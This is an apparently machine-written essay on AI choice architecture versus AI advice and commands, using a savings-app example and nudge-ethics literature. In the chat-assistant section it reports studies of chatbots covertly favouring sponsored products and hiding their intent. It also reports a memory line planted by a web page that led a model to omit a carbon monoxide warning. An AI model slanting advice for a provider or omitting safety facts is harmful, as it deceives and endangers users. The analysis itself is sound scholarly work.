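# AI that shapes choices and AI that gives advice or orders: consent, oversight and influence

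## What it means to shape a choice and to direct one

AI systems influence what people do in two broad ways. They *shape* a choice when they arrange the setting in which a person makes it, as when a video service's software picks the clips for the first screen, or a phone's setup page appears with some boxes already ticked. They *direct* a choice when they tell a person what to think or do, as when a chatbot tells a user which laptop to buy, or delivery software sends a courier to the next address.

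Arguments about directing people's choices are as old as political philosophy. The debate about shaping them took its modern form in 2008, when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*, which argued that policy-makers could improve people's decisions without bans or taxes by changing how options are presented. AI has extended both kinds of influence, because one firm's ranking software or assistant can reach millions of people and adapt to each of them. A common worry is that shaping affects people without their notice or consent. Nobody agrees to the order of a list, and few people think about it, whereas someone who receives an instruction knows it and can object. Whether this worry is justified depends partly on evidence and partly on the meanings of "shaping" and "directing", which writers on the subject use loosely.

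Suppose a savings app offers four funds, and Fund A pays the provider the most, so the provider wants savers to end up in it. The app can list Fund A first, preselect it so that a saver who taps "continue" buys it, or recommend it through its chat assistant. Alternatively, the saver's employer, which runs the workplace scheme, can give the instruction to use Fund A, and the app moves the money.

### Shaping: nudges, defaults and rankings

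A *choice environment* is the set of options a person sees, along with their order, how they are presented, which one, if any, is preselected, and how much effort each takes. In the savings app, it includes the four funds, the size of the buttons and the number of taps it takes to leave Fund A later. The *choice architect* is whoever arranges this environment, and may be software.

A *nudge* is one kind of change to that environment. *The ethics of nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020) adopts Thaler and Sunstein's definition, on which a nudge predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or much changing the economic incentives. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, point out that, read literally, this definition counts a 10,000-volt electric shock as a nudge, because a shock is not an economic incentive. They prefer a version by Daniel Hausman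 and Brynn Welch, which also rules out appreciably increasing the time, trouble or social sanctions attached to the alternatives. Shaping a choice is therefore broader than nudging. An app that puts Fund A at the top of the list nudges its users, while one that hides the other three funds behind six screens and a phone call also shapes the choice but imposes too much trouble to count as a nudge.

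A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. The standard example is retirement saving. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, which found that automatic enrolment raised participation among new hires in US plans from 49% to 86%. A tax subsidy for saving is not a nudge, because it changes the financial return on saving. In Denmark, such subsidies produced about one extra cent of saving for each dollar the government spent, and automatic contributions were far more effective. AI lets a provider choose a different default for each person. The savings app could predict from a saver's age and past behaviour which fund she is least likely to switch out of, and preselect it.

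Article 2 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, in the text that Prighter publishes, defines *ranking* as the relative prominence that a service gives to goods or services, or the relevance that a search engine gives to results. The definition covers virtual assistants and applies even if the user gets only one result. The Act binds only the largest platforms, so it probably wouldn't cover a savings app, but the definition is still useful there. By that definition, a voice assistant that answers "which fund?" with a single name has ranked all four. *Recommender systems* also rank, selecting and ordering items for each user, usually by predicting clicks, viewing time or other responses. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) classes them as choice architecture because they already govern which options users see and how.

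It can be hard to say whether a recommender's ranking is intended. Schmidt and Engelen separate arrangements that somebody designed from those that merely came about, and hold that worries about manipulation and the abuse of power apply only to the designed ones. Suppose the provider sets its ranking software to maximise revenue per saver. Revenue rises when Fund A comes first, so the software puts it first, though no employee chose that order. It seems fair to count the result as intended, because somebody chose the goal and could have foreseen where it would lead, but it may still be hard to find a person who can explain the order. The legal scholar Karen Yeung analyses systems of this sort as regulation by design.

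### Directing: advice, persuasion and commands

The words "do this" can be an order, a piece of advice or a sales pitch. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes separated the three by the reasons behind them. Someone who gives a command offers no reason beyond his own will, while someone who gives counsel, or advice, argues from the benefit to the hearer. Exhortation is counsel "vehemently pressed", with metaphors and appeals to common passions in place of strict reasoning. Hobbes took this vehemence as a sign that the speaker wanted something for himself. If the savings app's assistant tells the saver that Fund A holds more bonds, which suits someone who will retire in five years, that is advice. A message that savers like her are rushing into Fund A is exhortation, and a notice that her employer requires Fund A is a command.

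The word *persuasion* has a more favourable sense today. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents sway one another, defines it as supplying information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, so that it comes to prefer the requested act. Coercion works by threatening or imposing penalties. Some commands rely on coercion, as when an employer backs an order with a threat to stop matching a worker's contributions. Others rely on accepted authority. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, a person who accepts an authority follows its directive instead of weighing the reasons themselves.

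Two of Hobbes's remarks apply closely to the savings app. His first condition for a good counsellor is that the counsellor's interests do not conflict with those of the person who asks. An assistant that a provider has built to favour the more expensive fund fails this condition from the start. Hobbes also observed that a person who promises to follow counsel turns it into a command. A saver does much the same when she switches on a setting that carries out every recommendation automatically.

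If the app tells the saver to switch to Fund A by Friday or lose her employer's contribution, she has received a command, but she can still refuse it and give up the contribution. If the employer instead has the app move the money itself, the command goes to the app and the saver has no decision left to influence. This second case can be treated as the outer limit of directing, where it becomes control.

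### Covert and overt

Whether an influence shapes or directs a choice is separate from whether the person can see it. An influence is *covert* when its existence or aim is hidden from the person, and *overt* when both are visible. Hansen and Jespersen's workable test for nudges is whether the person in the situation could reasonably be expected to work out both the intention and the means. This is stricter than the publicity principle that Thaler and Sunstein borrow from John Rawls, which roughly requires a policy-maker to be able and willing to defend a policy in public. A provider that mentions its extra fee on page 40 of its terms could perhaps defend itself in public, but a saver looking at the list would still not know why Fund A comes first.

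The two distinctions cross, and the savings app can occupy any of the four cells.

| | Covert | Overt |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaping** | Undisclosed top placement: Fund A heads the list, with no sign that it pays the provider more. | Labelled default: Fund A is preselected, and a note beside it gives the reason, the provider's extra fee and a one-tap way to change it. |
| **Directing** | Slanted answer: the saver asks which fund suits her, and the assistant argues for Fund A and leaves out the fee. | Open recommendation: the assistant recommends Fund A, gives its reasons and states that the provider earns more from it. |

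A default can be a transparent or a non-transparent nudge. Hansen and Jespersen count a printer reset to double-sided printing as transparent, because the user is bound to notice the sheet that comes out. They count a switch from opt-in to opt-out organ donation as non-transparent, because few people outside the field have ever thought about that default. Designers can also make an AI's influence overt deliberately. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in extended reality, allows the system to act as choice architect provided that it marks and explains its own highlights, lets the user turn them down or off, and asks for consent where the stakes are high.

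Much of the case against shaping applies specifically to the left-hand column of this table. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudging techniques "work best in the dark", and critics have treated remarks like this as a judgment on all nudging. Hansen and Jespersen respond with nudges that work in full view, such as the fly etched in a urinal, the sticker beside a light switch, and the question about organ donation that a driver must answer to get a licence. Some of these work because people notice them. Hansen and Jespersen rely more on examples than on measurement, and they concede that visibility can weaken a nudge when people do not share its aim. Few savers want to raise the provider's fee income, so Bovens may well be right about commercial cases like this one.

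One simple way to sort the objections is to keep the mode fixed and change the visibility. If an objection to top placement disappears once the app discloses the fee beside the list, it was an objection to concealment, and it applies equally to the slanted answer. Other objections remain after disclosure. For example, people still tend to stick with a labelled default out of inertia. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Schmidt and Engelen quote, would rather "be made a better chooser" than have someone exploit his thoughtlessness, and that complaint applies to a labelled default too.

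An influence that people can see may still be hard to escape. When road planners in Philadelphia painted illusions of speed bumps on a half-mile of street, average speed fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour within a month, even though, as Hansen and Jespersen note, drivers could see the trick as soon as they had passed it. Whether an influence is hidden also does not settle whether it is *manipulation*, roughly a wrongful influence that is neither honest persuasion nor force. Schmidt and Engelen give the example of a hypnotist who announces his intentions at the start of the act.

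### Chat assistants do both at once

On a results page, a reader can usually tell the list apart from any advice printed beside it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) observes that a conversation removes this boundary, because the same model answers the question, selects the products and writes their descriptions. When the savings assistant replies with two paragraphs on Fund A, a sentence on Fund C and nothing on the other two, it has both advised the saver and set the list she will choose from.

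The modes are hard to separate even in an experiment designed for that purpose. Salvi and colleagues had people choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot, with a random fifth of the titles secretly sponsored. One chatbot placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. Others were told to persuade, one with warnings and labels and another with instructions to hide its intent. The persuading chatbots used the same carousel of books as the neutral one, so any effect of persuasion is added to that of the display. No condition combined labels with neutral placement, so the overt-shaping cell of the table is empty.

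Omission is the clearest case of advice shaping a choice. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. With neutral memory, 4% to 16% of answers left out something critical to the decision. When the memory included one line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers, this rose to between 12% and 64%, depending on the model, and 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to run a generator out of the rain. After a web page had planted a similar preference in its memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replied "Under an eave or awning." The reply contained nothing false, but it dropped the carbon monoxide warning.

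The same stored line also made the models more directive. On the twenty decisions that depended on the user's own values, the share of answers that picked an option without setting out the trade-off rose from 3% or less to as much as 38%. Two AI judges graded the answers and counted an omission only when both found the item absent, so the rates for missing information are probably too low.

A change of layout can also change the advice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with operator instructions that gently favoured a sponsor, and most recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price of the alternative. This is the same kind of slant as in the savings app's answer, with airlines in place of funds. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models, with a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and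 an unsponsored one at $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule. The models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, presumably because a table puts the two prices side by side. Scripts played the users, so the figures measure what assistants recommend, not what people buy. They do show that users can sometimes undo bad advice by asking for a different layout, though they have to suspect a problem first.

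### The question, stated precisely

A fair comparison of shaping and directing holds the amount of influence and its visibility equal. Comparing a weak nudge with a forceful order, or a hidden ranking with an honest recommendation, would show little because each pair also differs in strength or openness. Influence is equal if, for example, 25 in 100 savers would pick Fund A unprompted, and either top placement or a chat recommendation would raise that number to 35. Visibility is equal if undisclosed placement is compared with a slanted answer, and a labelled default with an open recommendation. The question is then whether shaping is harder to refuse, notice, record or correct than directing.

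Refusing depends on how much effort and money the saver needs to end up in another fund. Noticing means she realises that something is influencing her, and roughly in which direction. Recording and correcting involve *oversight*, the ability of people other than the influencer and the influenced to detect, judge and correct the influence. An auditor would need to know which order of funds each saver saw on a given day, or what the assistant told her and what it left out. Either mode could be easier to correct. A provider can reorder a list for every future saver overnight, but the people who bought Fund A last year still hold it, whether they chose it because of a list or because of something the assistant said.

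## The case that shaping escapes consent and oversight

An instruction has no effect until somebody receives it. When the savings app's assistant tells a saver to buy Fund A, she has the words in front of her, and she can ask for the reason, ignore them, or send a screenshot to her union. When the app merely lists Fund A first, she has no message to question and none to show to anyone else. Critics of nudging have built several arguments on this difference. In their strongest form, they combine as follows:

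1. To consent to an influence, refuse it or complain about it, a person has to know that it exists.
2. A directive works through the person's attention, so anyone who follows one knows at least that somebody told her something.
3. Shaping can work without her attention, and she may take the result for her own unaided choice.
4. Regulators, journalists and courts learn about most wrongful influence from the people on the receiving end.
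5. So if two influences are equally strong, and the people behind them equally secretive about their aims, shaping gives the person fewer occasions to refuse and gives outsiders fewer complaints to act on.

The argument doesn't require shaping to be more powerful than directives, and it allows that some nudges are obvious. A saver who reads a slanted answer knows that she has received advice but doesn't know about the fee behind it, while a saver whose choices are shaped may not know about the influence or the fee. Knowing that she has received advice may lead the first saver to ask a second question, or it may only make her trust the answer. The claim about outsiders is empirical, and it weakens wherever an auditor can inspect a system without waiting for a complaint.

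### Influence that bypasses deliberation

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch gave the best-known version of the argument about consent in a 2010 article, which Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). They distinguish freedom, the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, her control over her own evaluations and deliberation. A default barely affects freedom but can still reduce autonomy, because the outcome then reflects the choice architect's tactics as well as the person's own weighing of the options.

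Hausman and Welch compare two employers. The first sets up a voluntary retirement plan, and employees save more mainly because they now have a plan to join. The second knows the mistakes her employees tend to make about saving, and designs a plan around those mistakes so that contributions rise over time. Both may do their employees a great deal of good, but Hausman and Welch consider only the second employer paternalistic.

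Hausman and Welch accept some paternalistic laws, such as compulsory seat belts, but they don't find nudges easier to accept. They imagine that subliminal messages work and that a government briefly flashes "Brush your teeth!" during prime-time television. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has chosen to do so, though from a limited set of options, while a viewer who brushes his teeth because of the flash has not chosen in that sense. Hausman and Welch therefore think the flash may be the greater threat to liberty, broadly conceived. Gingerich (2015) quotes their general claim that nudges are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty "as is overt coercion" to the extent that they are attempts to undermine a person's control over her deliberation.

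The example is awkward for a case against shaping because "Brush your teeth!" is an order. The government in the story tells people what to do in a way they cannot perceive, without changing how their choices are arranged, so it is directing them covertly. To extend the worry to rankings and defaults, one has to show that they bypass deliberation as the flash does. The comparison is fair for a saver who taps "continue" past a preselected fund without reading the screen, but much weaker for one who reads all four descriptions and then picks the fund at the top.

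Hausman and Welch add some qualifications. Some shaping is unavoidable, and they hold that it must therefore be permissible. Cooling-off periods and forms that require an answer counteract errors without pushing anyone towards a particular option. It also matters whether the arrangement distorts a decision more than it would have been distorted anyway, since diners in a cafeteria respond to the position of the dishes whether or not anyone planned it. But they insist that deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another, even where accident would have had as strong an effect. An alphabetical list would also put Fund A first, so the saver would have seen the same screen, but on their view she has a complaint if the provider chose the order for the sake of its fee.

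A defender of shaping can object that argument is never purely rational either, since a warm smile or an air of authority may do much of the persuading. Hausman and Welch concede this but reply that someone who offers facts and valid arguments is trying to inform the other person's judgment, while someone who exploits inattention is trying to replace it. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't favour either mode, since an assistant whose provider has instructed it to sell Fund A isn't trying to inform the user's judgment, however many true things it says.

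The provider might also claim a kind of advance consent, because savers would have agreed if they had thought clearly about it. Hausman's later paper, *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), undercuts that claim. He writes that Thaler and Sunstein judge a nudge by the person's own "purified" preferences, but that behavioural economics has found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options to purify. If so, a choice architect who appeals to what people would have wanted is partly deciding it for them.

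If open constraint is sometimes less insidious than a nudge, a government might do better to choose constraint. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism in her book *Against Autonomy* (2013). Hausman and Welch stop well short of preferring force in general.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Hausman and Welch leave it unclear how to tell a nudge that takes over someone's deliberation from one that only contributes to it. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum propose awareness as the test. They imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work later. She can point out that shoppers stay out late in summer, so longer hours would bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff understand what she is doing and can refuse. She can also threaten their jobs, which is coercion because it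 leaves them no acceptable alternative. Even then, they know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they stayed late.

Manipulation, on their account, is hidden influence that interferes with how a person makes decisions and leaves her unable to say quite why she acted as she did. They write that she "feels played", whereas a coerced person feels used.

Cass Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too hard to define. When a government puts a graphic photograph on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes the photograph work? Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that usually hold, and that an influence is hidden when it violates them. A smoker can guess roughly why the photograph is there. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to add it so that smokers would switch to drinking, the same photograph would be a hidden influence. This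 standard also applies to the savings app. A saver may reasonably assume that the fund at the top is popular or suitable, and ranking funds by the provider's fee violates that assumption.

Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in decision-making, such as the weight people give to facts that come easily to mind, and they do it better when they can target a particular person's weaknesses. But Susser and colleagues require only that the influence be hidden. In their example, a martini lover ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of her do not manipulate her, because they are tempting her openly. Other friends do manipulate her by secretly agreeing to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, even though the articles are true and she thinks she should stay sober. Michael Klenk and other philosophers dispute that manipulation has to be hidden.

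Some shaping is acceptable on this account. Susser and colleagues judge that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are transparent and counteract people's weaknesses instead of exploiting them. They also don't regard Uber's automatic queuing of a driver's next ride as clearly manipulative, because drivers can see it happen. Directives can be manipulative too, for example if the dealership manager backs an order with a threat of dismissal that she has no power to carry out.

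The link to shaping comes from Susser and colleagues' examples of online manipulation. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless", which advertisers could use to target them. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering tools for such targeting. Susser and colleagues consider the practice undoubtedly manipulative if it took place. A teenager in this position would see the advertisement but not why it arrived that evening, and timing is part of the choice environment. Much covert persuasion online similarly hides how a visible message was selected. This supports the view that shaping makes concealment easy, though the slanted answer shows that a provider can also conceal things by leaving them out of a text.

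### From rules to hypernudges

*‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) draws a similar contrast in law. A law can prohibit some conduct and threaten a penalty, or a regulator can build the standard into an object, such as an ignition lock that stops a car from starting until the occupants have fastened their seat belts. Under a seat-belt law like the one in Hausman and Welch, a driver can break the law and pay the fine, or tell a magistrate why she had to drive to hospital with a broken collarbone and no belt. With the lock, she has nobody to make that case to before the engine starts. A companion article, *The Forms and Limits of Choice Architecture as a Tool of Government* (2016), describes design-based control broadly as purposefully shaping the environment, and the things and beings in it, towards particular ends.

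A nudge is a softer form of the same thing. Yeung's standard case is the speed hump, which a driver can cross at full speed if she accepts the jolt. Yeung analyses regulation as a cycle of gathering information, setting a standard, and changing behaviour to meet it. With a speed hump, engineers set the standard once, and the hump then applies it to everyone, including ambulances. Her *hypernudge* is a nudge in which software runs the whole cycle continuously. In her example, if a driver ignores a turn suggested by Google Maps, the app works out a new route from the driver's new position and live traffic data.

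Feedback flows in three directions in such a system. The software adjusts the person's choice environment as her behaviour and surroundings change. Data about her go back to the choice architect, who can store them and use them for other purposes. The software also adjusts her environment using trends across all users, so it can act on tendencies she has never noticed in herself.

If the savings app worked like this, it would update constantly, so the list a saver wanted to complain about on Monday might be gone by Tuesday. It would use personal data, so her colleague would see a different list and they would learn little by comparing the two. Feedback would show the provider which arrangement kept people like her in Fund A, without anyone needing a theory of why. Scale also matters. Yeung observes that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single hypernudge by Facebook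 can affect millions of users at once.

Google Maps is a less convincing example than it looks, because the app spends most of the journey telling the driver where to turn, and she hears every instruction and can disobey it. She doesn't see the routes the app rejected. Search results and news feeds suit Yeung's argument better, because they influence people only through what they select. Yeung's article analyses how hypernudges work but doesn't measure how much they influence people, so its description of them as "extremely powerful" still needs testing.

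In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (2022), the behavioural economist Stuart Mills defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. He distinguishes this from personalisation alone, which he points out is not new. Some US school districts have used just a short script to send students text messages about their financial aid applications, with different wording for those who had not begun, those who were halfway through and those who had finished. A hypernudge is harder to refuse than an ordinary nudge, because a driver who has crossed a speed hump has finished with it, whereas a person who declines one suggestion from a feed immediately gets another. The exchange ends only when she accepts or leaves the service, and leaving a social network can mean losing touch with people.

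Mills also doubts that giving users more control would make such systems easy to understand. Suppose a platform ranks posts by the formula

Score = A*x* + B*y* + C*z*,

where *x*, *y* and *z* measure a post's likes, its recency and its similarity to what the user has read before, and the user sets the weights A, B and C so that they add up to 100%. She controls the weights, but the platform still decides what counts as "similar", and strangers change her feed whenever they like a post. Real systems have many more terms. In 2013 a Facebook engineering manager put the number of variables in the News Feed at up to 100,000. A journalist's analysis a year later attributed 75% of the variation to just five, though Mills doubts that this figure would survive serious statistical scrutiny. If it is roughly right, a simple summary of a feed might tell users more than the full specification would.

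Yeung argues that disclosure fails as a route to consent. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. Even someone who had read them all would have agreed only to the processing of her data, and Yeung holds that this does not waive a separate right not to be deceived. She then considers what notice Facebook could give if it wanted to sway an election. Telling users that the feed's algorithm serves the company's commercial success would be too vague. A notice that the algorithm favours Facebook's preferred candidates might be enough, but only for users who read it, since they would have knowingly accepted a slanted feed by staying.

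When Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether emotions spread, it relied on their acceptance of its terms of service as informed consent. Yeung thinks the users could not reasonably have expected such an experiment. She adds that Facebook had probably not thought of the experiment when it wrote the terms, so it could not have listed it as a purpose. The same problem would arise for any system whose operators later find new uses for its data.

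### When software is the choice architect

A person with a complaint also needs someone to take it to. Suppose an employee of the savings provider arranges the four funds by hand. A saver who objects can, at least in principle, find that employee and ask for the reason. If the provider then sets a timer so that the app shows one order on weekdays and another at weekends, the employee is absent when the list changes, but she chose both orders and can defend them. If the provider instead uses learning software that maximises revenue, the software picks a separate order for each saver that no employee can explain. In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for situations like this, in which people cannot predict or fully control what a learning machine does, so it seems unfair to blame them for it.

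Besides setting the revenue goal, people at the provider wrote or bought the software, decided to use it on savers, chose which parts of the screen it could alter, and supplied the data it learned from. Together these decisions seem enough to make the provider responsible for the result, even though it delegated the task to a machine. The saver's practical problem remains, because the people who made those decisions may work in different departments or firms. A provider can also use the standard defence of nudging, that she was always free to choose another fund, but this defence is much weaker when the software responds to each refusal with a new arrangement.

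Learning software also creates a difficulty for the hidden-influence account, because Susser and colleagues require that somebody intended the influence to be hidden. Suppose the software starts moving the fee table one screen further down for anxious savers because this keeps them in Fund A, and no employee ever learns of it. On a strict reading, nobody has manipulated those savers, even though they are in the same position as if somebody had. If choosing the revenue goal is enough to make a ranking intended, it should be enough here too. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the charge of manipulation by not knowing what its own system does.

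Directives can have the same problem, since a chat assistant that has learned to recommend Fund A may be just as hard to explain as a ranking that puts the fund first. But the saver at least has the assistant's words, and she can hold the provider to them without knowing how the model produced them.

### Whether the public can keep watch

The economist Edward Glaeser raised the problem of public control in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006), two years before *Nudge* appeared. He uses "soft paternalism" for government measures, including default rules, that change behaviour without changing what people can choose. Taxes and bans are "hard" paternalism. Glaeser argues that voters can see the size of a cigarette tax and set limits on it in advance. He thinks soft measures are harder to monitor, because effective ones have to suit the situation and use creative language, and nobody can easily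 say when an official has gone too far.

He also expects governments to abuse soft measures more than hard ones, because soft measures provoke less opposition. Smokers vote against politicians who tax tobacco, and drinkers were eager to end Prohibition. But a successful campaign against smoking persuades the public that smoking is bad, which makes the politician behind it more popular.

Glaeser generally agrees with Thaler and Sunstein that soft paternalism does less damage than hard paternalism, and he offers his arguments as reasons for caution. He focuses on the forms that change beliefs, saying he lacks the space to treat each form separately. One of his examples is the American debate over same-sex marriage, where he thinks it would be easier to discuss the right size of a tax than to write rules for what politicians may say about traditional marriage. Another is smoking, where he gives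 official health warnings some of the credit for the fall in annual consumption per American from 2,768 cigarettes in 1963 to 1,320 in 2004.

These are cases of telling people what to think. The monitoring problem Glaeser describes is the difficulty of policing language, and it applies most directly to persuasive advice, including advice from a chatbot that phrases its recommendation differently for every user. A default doesn't have this problem. "New members join Fund A unless they choose another fund" is a single sentence that a legislature can debate and a newspaper can print, and a statistician can count how many members stay. In this respect a default is more like a tax than a speech. On monitoring, then, Glaeser's argument seems to count against directing at least as much as against shaping.

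His point about opposition carries over a little better, though for a different reason. A default needn't change anyone's beliefs, so it won't win a politician admirers as an anti-smoking campaign might, but it may still meet little resistance because the people it affects don't notice it. Farrell (2011) makes a related objection in *Nudge and Democracy*, where he presents an article he wrote with Cosma Shalizi. He explains that they object to nudging because it "doesn't have much in the way of feedback", not because it is coercive. The hypernudges Yeung describes do depend on feedback, but that feedback is data about behaviour. A provider can learn from it that a saver left Fund A after three weeks, but the saver can't use it to say that she resented being put there.

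In *The Power to Nudge* (2017), the political philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that suitably transparent and democratically controlled nudging avoids worries about one party's power over another. His argument is easiest to apply to a government that sets one default for everybody. A private provider answers to its customers and regulators, and its default may differ from saver to saver. Suppose each new member starts in the fund she is least likely to leave, according to the software's latest prediction. A regulator can publish that rule but can't tell from it which fund anyone was given.

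## The case that shaping is unavoidable and leaves people freer

A savings app that offers four funds has to list them in some order, and some savers will pick whichever fund comes first because of its position. Thaler and Sunstein build their defence of nudging on facts like this. People often decide badly by their own standards, for example by putting off saving or sticking with whatever they already have. The way a form presents the options also affects what people choose, so its designer can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that the designer may as well use this influence to help people, while leaving them free to choose something else.

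Defenders of this position sometimes call it libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it steers people for their own good, and libertarian because it removes no options. Schmidt stresses that a person's good here consists of her own interests and preferences, not an outside ideal. So if a saver has thought the matter through and would rather spend her money now, she has not made a mistake that her employer should correct.

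The claim that shaping leaves people freer rests on a comparison with mandates. An employer who orders everyone into Fund A closes off the other three funds, while one who preselects it lets people switch with a tap. In *The Storrs Lectures* (2013), Sunstein, who had just spent three years overseeing federal regulation under Obama, argued that governments should usually respond to people's errors with disclosure, warnings and default rules, though he did not rule out harder measures. But the comparison only shows that shaping leaves people freer than commands do. An assistant that recommends Fund A and gives its reasons also leaves all four funds open, and the saver can ignore the advice without penalty.

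The argument also depends on the saver being able to opt out in practice. Opting out takes only a tap, but she has to know about the option and get round to using it. Telling her about the default may not be enough, since De Marco and Douglas (2023) conclude that a nudge's transparency is at best weakly connected to how easily people can resist it.

Thaler and Sunstein add a safeguard, the publicity principle, under which policy-makers may use only methods they could and would defend in public. They don't have to give notice each time they use one. A pension provider could defend automatic enrolment at a members' meeting, but would find it harder to defend software that hides the fee table from anxious savers.

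Thaler and Sunstein's discussion of subliminal advertising shows that the publicity principle is not enough by itself. Suppose a government openly announces that it will use subliminal messages against violent crime, excessive drinking and tax evasion. In a passage Schmidt quotes, they say they would still tend to object, because this kind of manipulation is invisible and "thus impossible to monitor". The same reasoning seems to count against some personalised software. A company could announce that it arranges every screen to suit the individual user, and sincerely defend the policy, while no user could tell how the company had arranged her own screen.

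### What inevitability establishes

In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein writes that it is "pointless to object to choice architecture or nudging as such", since the weather and local customs nudge people too. He accepts that people can reasonably object to particular nudges. He is right that nobody can sensibly complain that a list has a first item. But a provider that runs revenue-maximising software on its savers picks the order of four funds for its effect on them, has the software search for the most effective order, and repeats the search for each saver.

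None of those further steps is inevitable. The provider could list the funds alphabetically, or shuffle them on every visit so that no fund gains overall. The app would also work without personalising the list.

Defaults are slightly different, because doing nothing always has some outcome. The app could preselect nothing and refuse to continue until the saver picks a fund, but she might put her phone down, and then her money stays in cash. That doesn't mean the provider must choose the default for its effect on her, or predict which fund she is least likely to leave.

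A defender can reply that once a provider knows the top fund in a list attracts extra savers, keeping the list alphabetical is also a decision. If the alphabet puts an expensive fund first, some savers will predictably pay more. This seems right, and it is a good reason to put a suitable fund first. But the argument only supports arrangements that help savers, so it doesn't justify a provider ranking funds by the fees it earns. Nor does it support personalisation, unless a separate order for each saver would serve them better than one well-chosen order for everybody.

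### Whether a good nudge gives reasons

A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a philosophy institute, contrasts two ways of getting a friend to save more for retirement. You could work through compound interest with her or change the default on her form. On the usual view, the calculation gives her reasons to save, while the changed default bypasses her reasoning. Defenders of nudging have often accepted this description and replied that such bypassing happens all the time anyway.

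The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. When a cafeteria displays one dish prominently, diners tend to see it as recommended. People reasonably rely on recommendations from those who know more than they do, and Levy thinks an unspoken recommendation can deserve the same trust. In a 2006 experiment by Craig McKenzie and colleagues, people who faced a default were more likely to explain their choice by saying it was what the experimenters wanted. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge can itself threaten autonomy, because it withholds a good reason from someone who could have used it.

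If Levy is right, a pre-ticked box beside Fund A works much like the sentence "we suggest Fund A", and the objection that shaping bypasses deliberation is much weaker. A provider that ticks the box to earn a fee would also be giving misleading advice. But because the advice isn't in words, the provider can tell a saver who complains that it never recommended anything.

In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas doubts that people recognise these recommendations. He imagines someone who takes every receipt she finds on the ground as a hint to visit the shop that issued it. Somebody may occasionally drop one for that purpose, but she hasn't recognised a recommendation, because she would have reacted the same way to any receipt. Diners who reach for food at eye level may be like her, responding to its visibility regardless of why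 it was put there. The same goes for a saver who would choose the top fund whether the provider had ranked the list by quality or by fee.

Douglas's larger complaint is that the defences of nudging would justify too much. He starts with a prison cafeteria whose staff put the healthiest food at eye level and tell the prisoners why. Schmidt argued in 2019 that a way of deciding is rational in an environment to the extent that it reliably achieves the person's ends there. Prisoners who grab what they see first will eat better in the rearranged cafeteria, so on this view the nudge has made their habit more rational.

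Suppose the room where prisoners eat is so cool that they drink too little, and the staff spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air. The staff explain what they are doing, everyone can see the spray, and there is nowhere else to eat. Thirst is normally a fairly reliable guide to when to drink, and in this room the spray makes it more reliable. If the hormone also works more strongly on prisoners who are more dehydrated, their response reflects how much reason they have to drink. By the standards Schmidt and Levy use to defend nudges, the staff have treated the prisoners as rational agents, a conclusion most people would find hard to accept.

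Defenders can look for a relevant difference between the food and the spray, or accept the conclusion. Douglas notes that the spray may also violate a person's right over her own body, so the comparison doesn't show that the two are equally bad. But it does suggest that respecting someone as a thinker takes more than serving her goals through a process that usually works. This is a pressing concern with learning software, which selects whatever arrangement produces the measured result, whether or not it works by giving people reasons.

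Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that a person can reason well while being nudged. On Parmer's account, nudges work by triggering heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Satisficing is often sensible, and a person can stop doing it when she sees a reason to look further. Parmer proposes that a responsible nudge should trigger a good rule for the situation, draw on the person's own view of what matters, and let her decide differently when she sees reason to.

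A grocer can meet all of these requirements and still manipulate his customers. In Parmer's example, he puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Shoppers see a snack that is good enough, have no reason to keep looking, and take it. They have reasoned well, and the grocer's plan depends on their doing so. It works better when they act on motives that are truly their own, because they then have no wish to resist.

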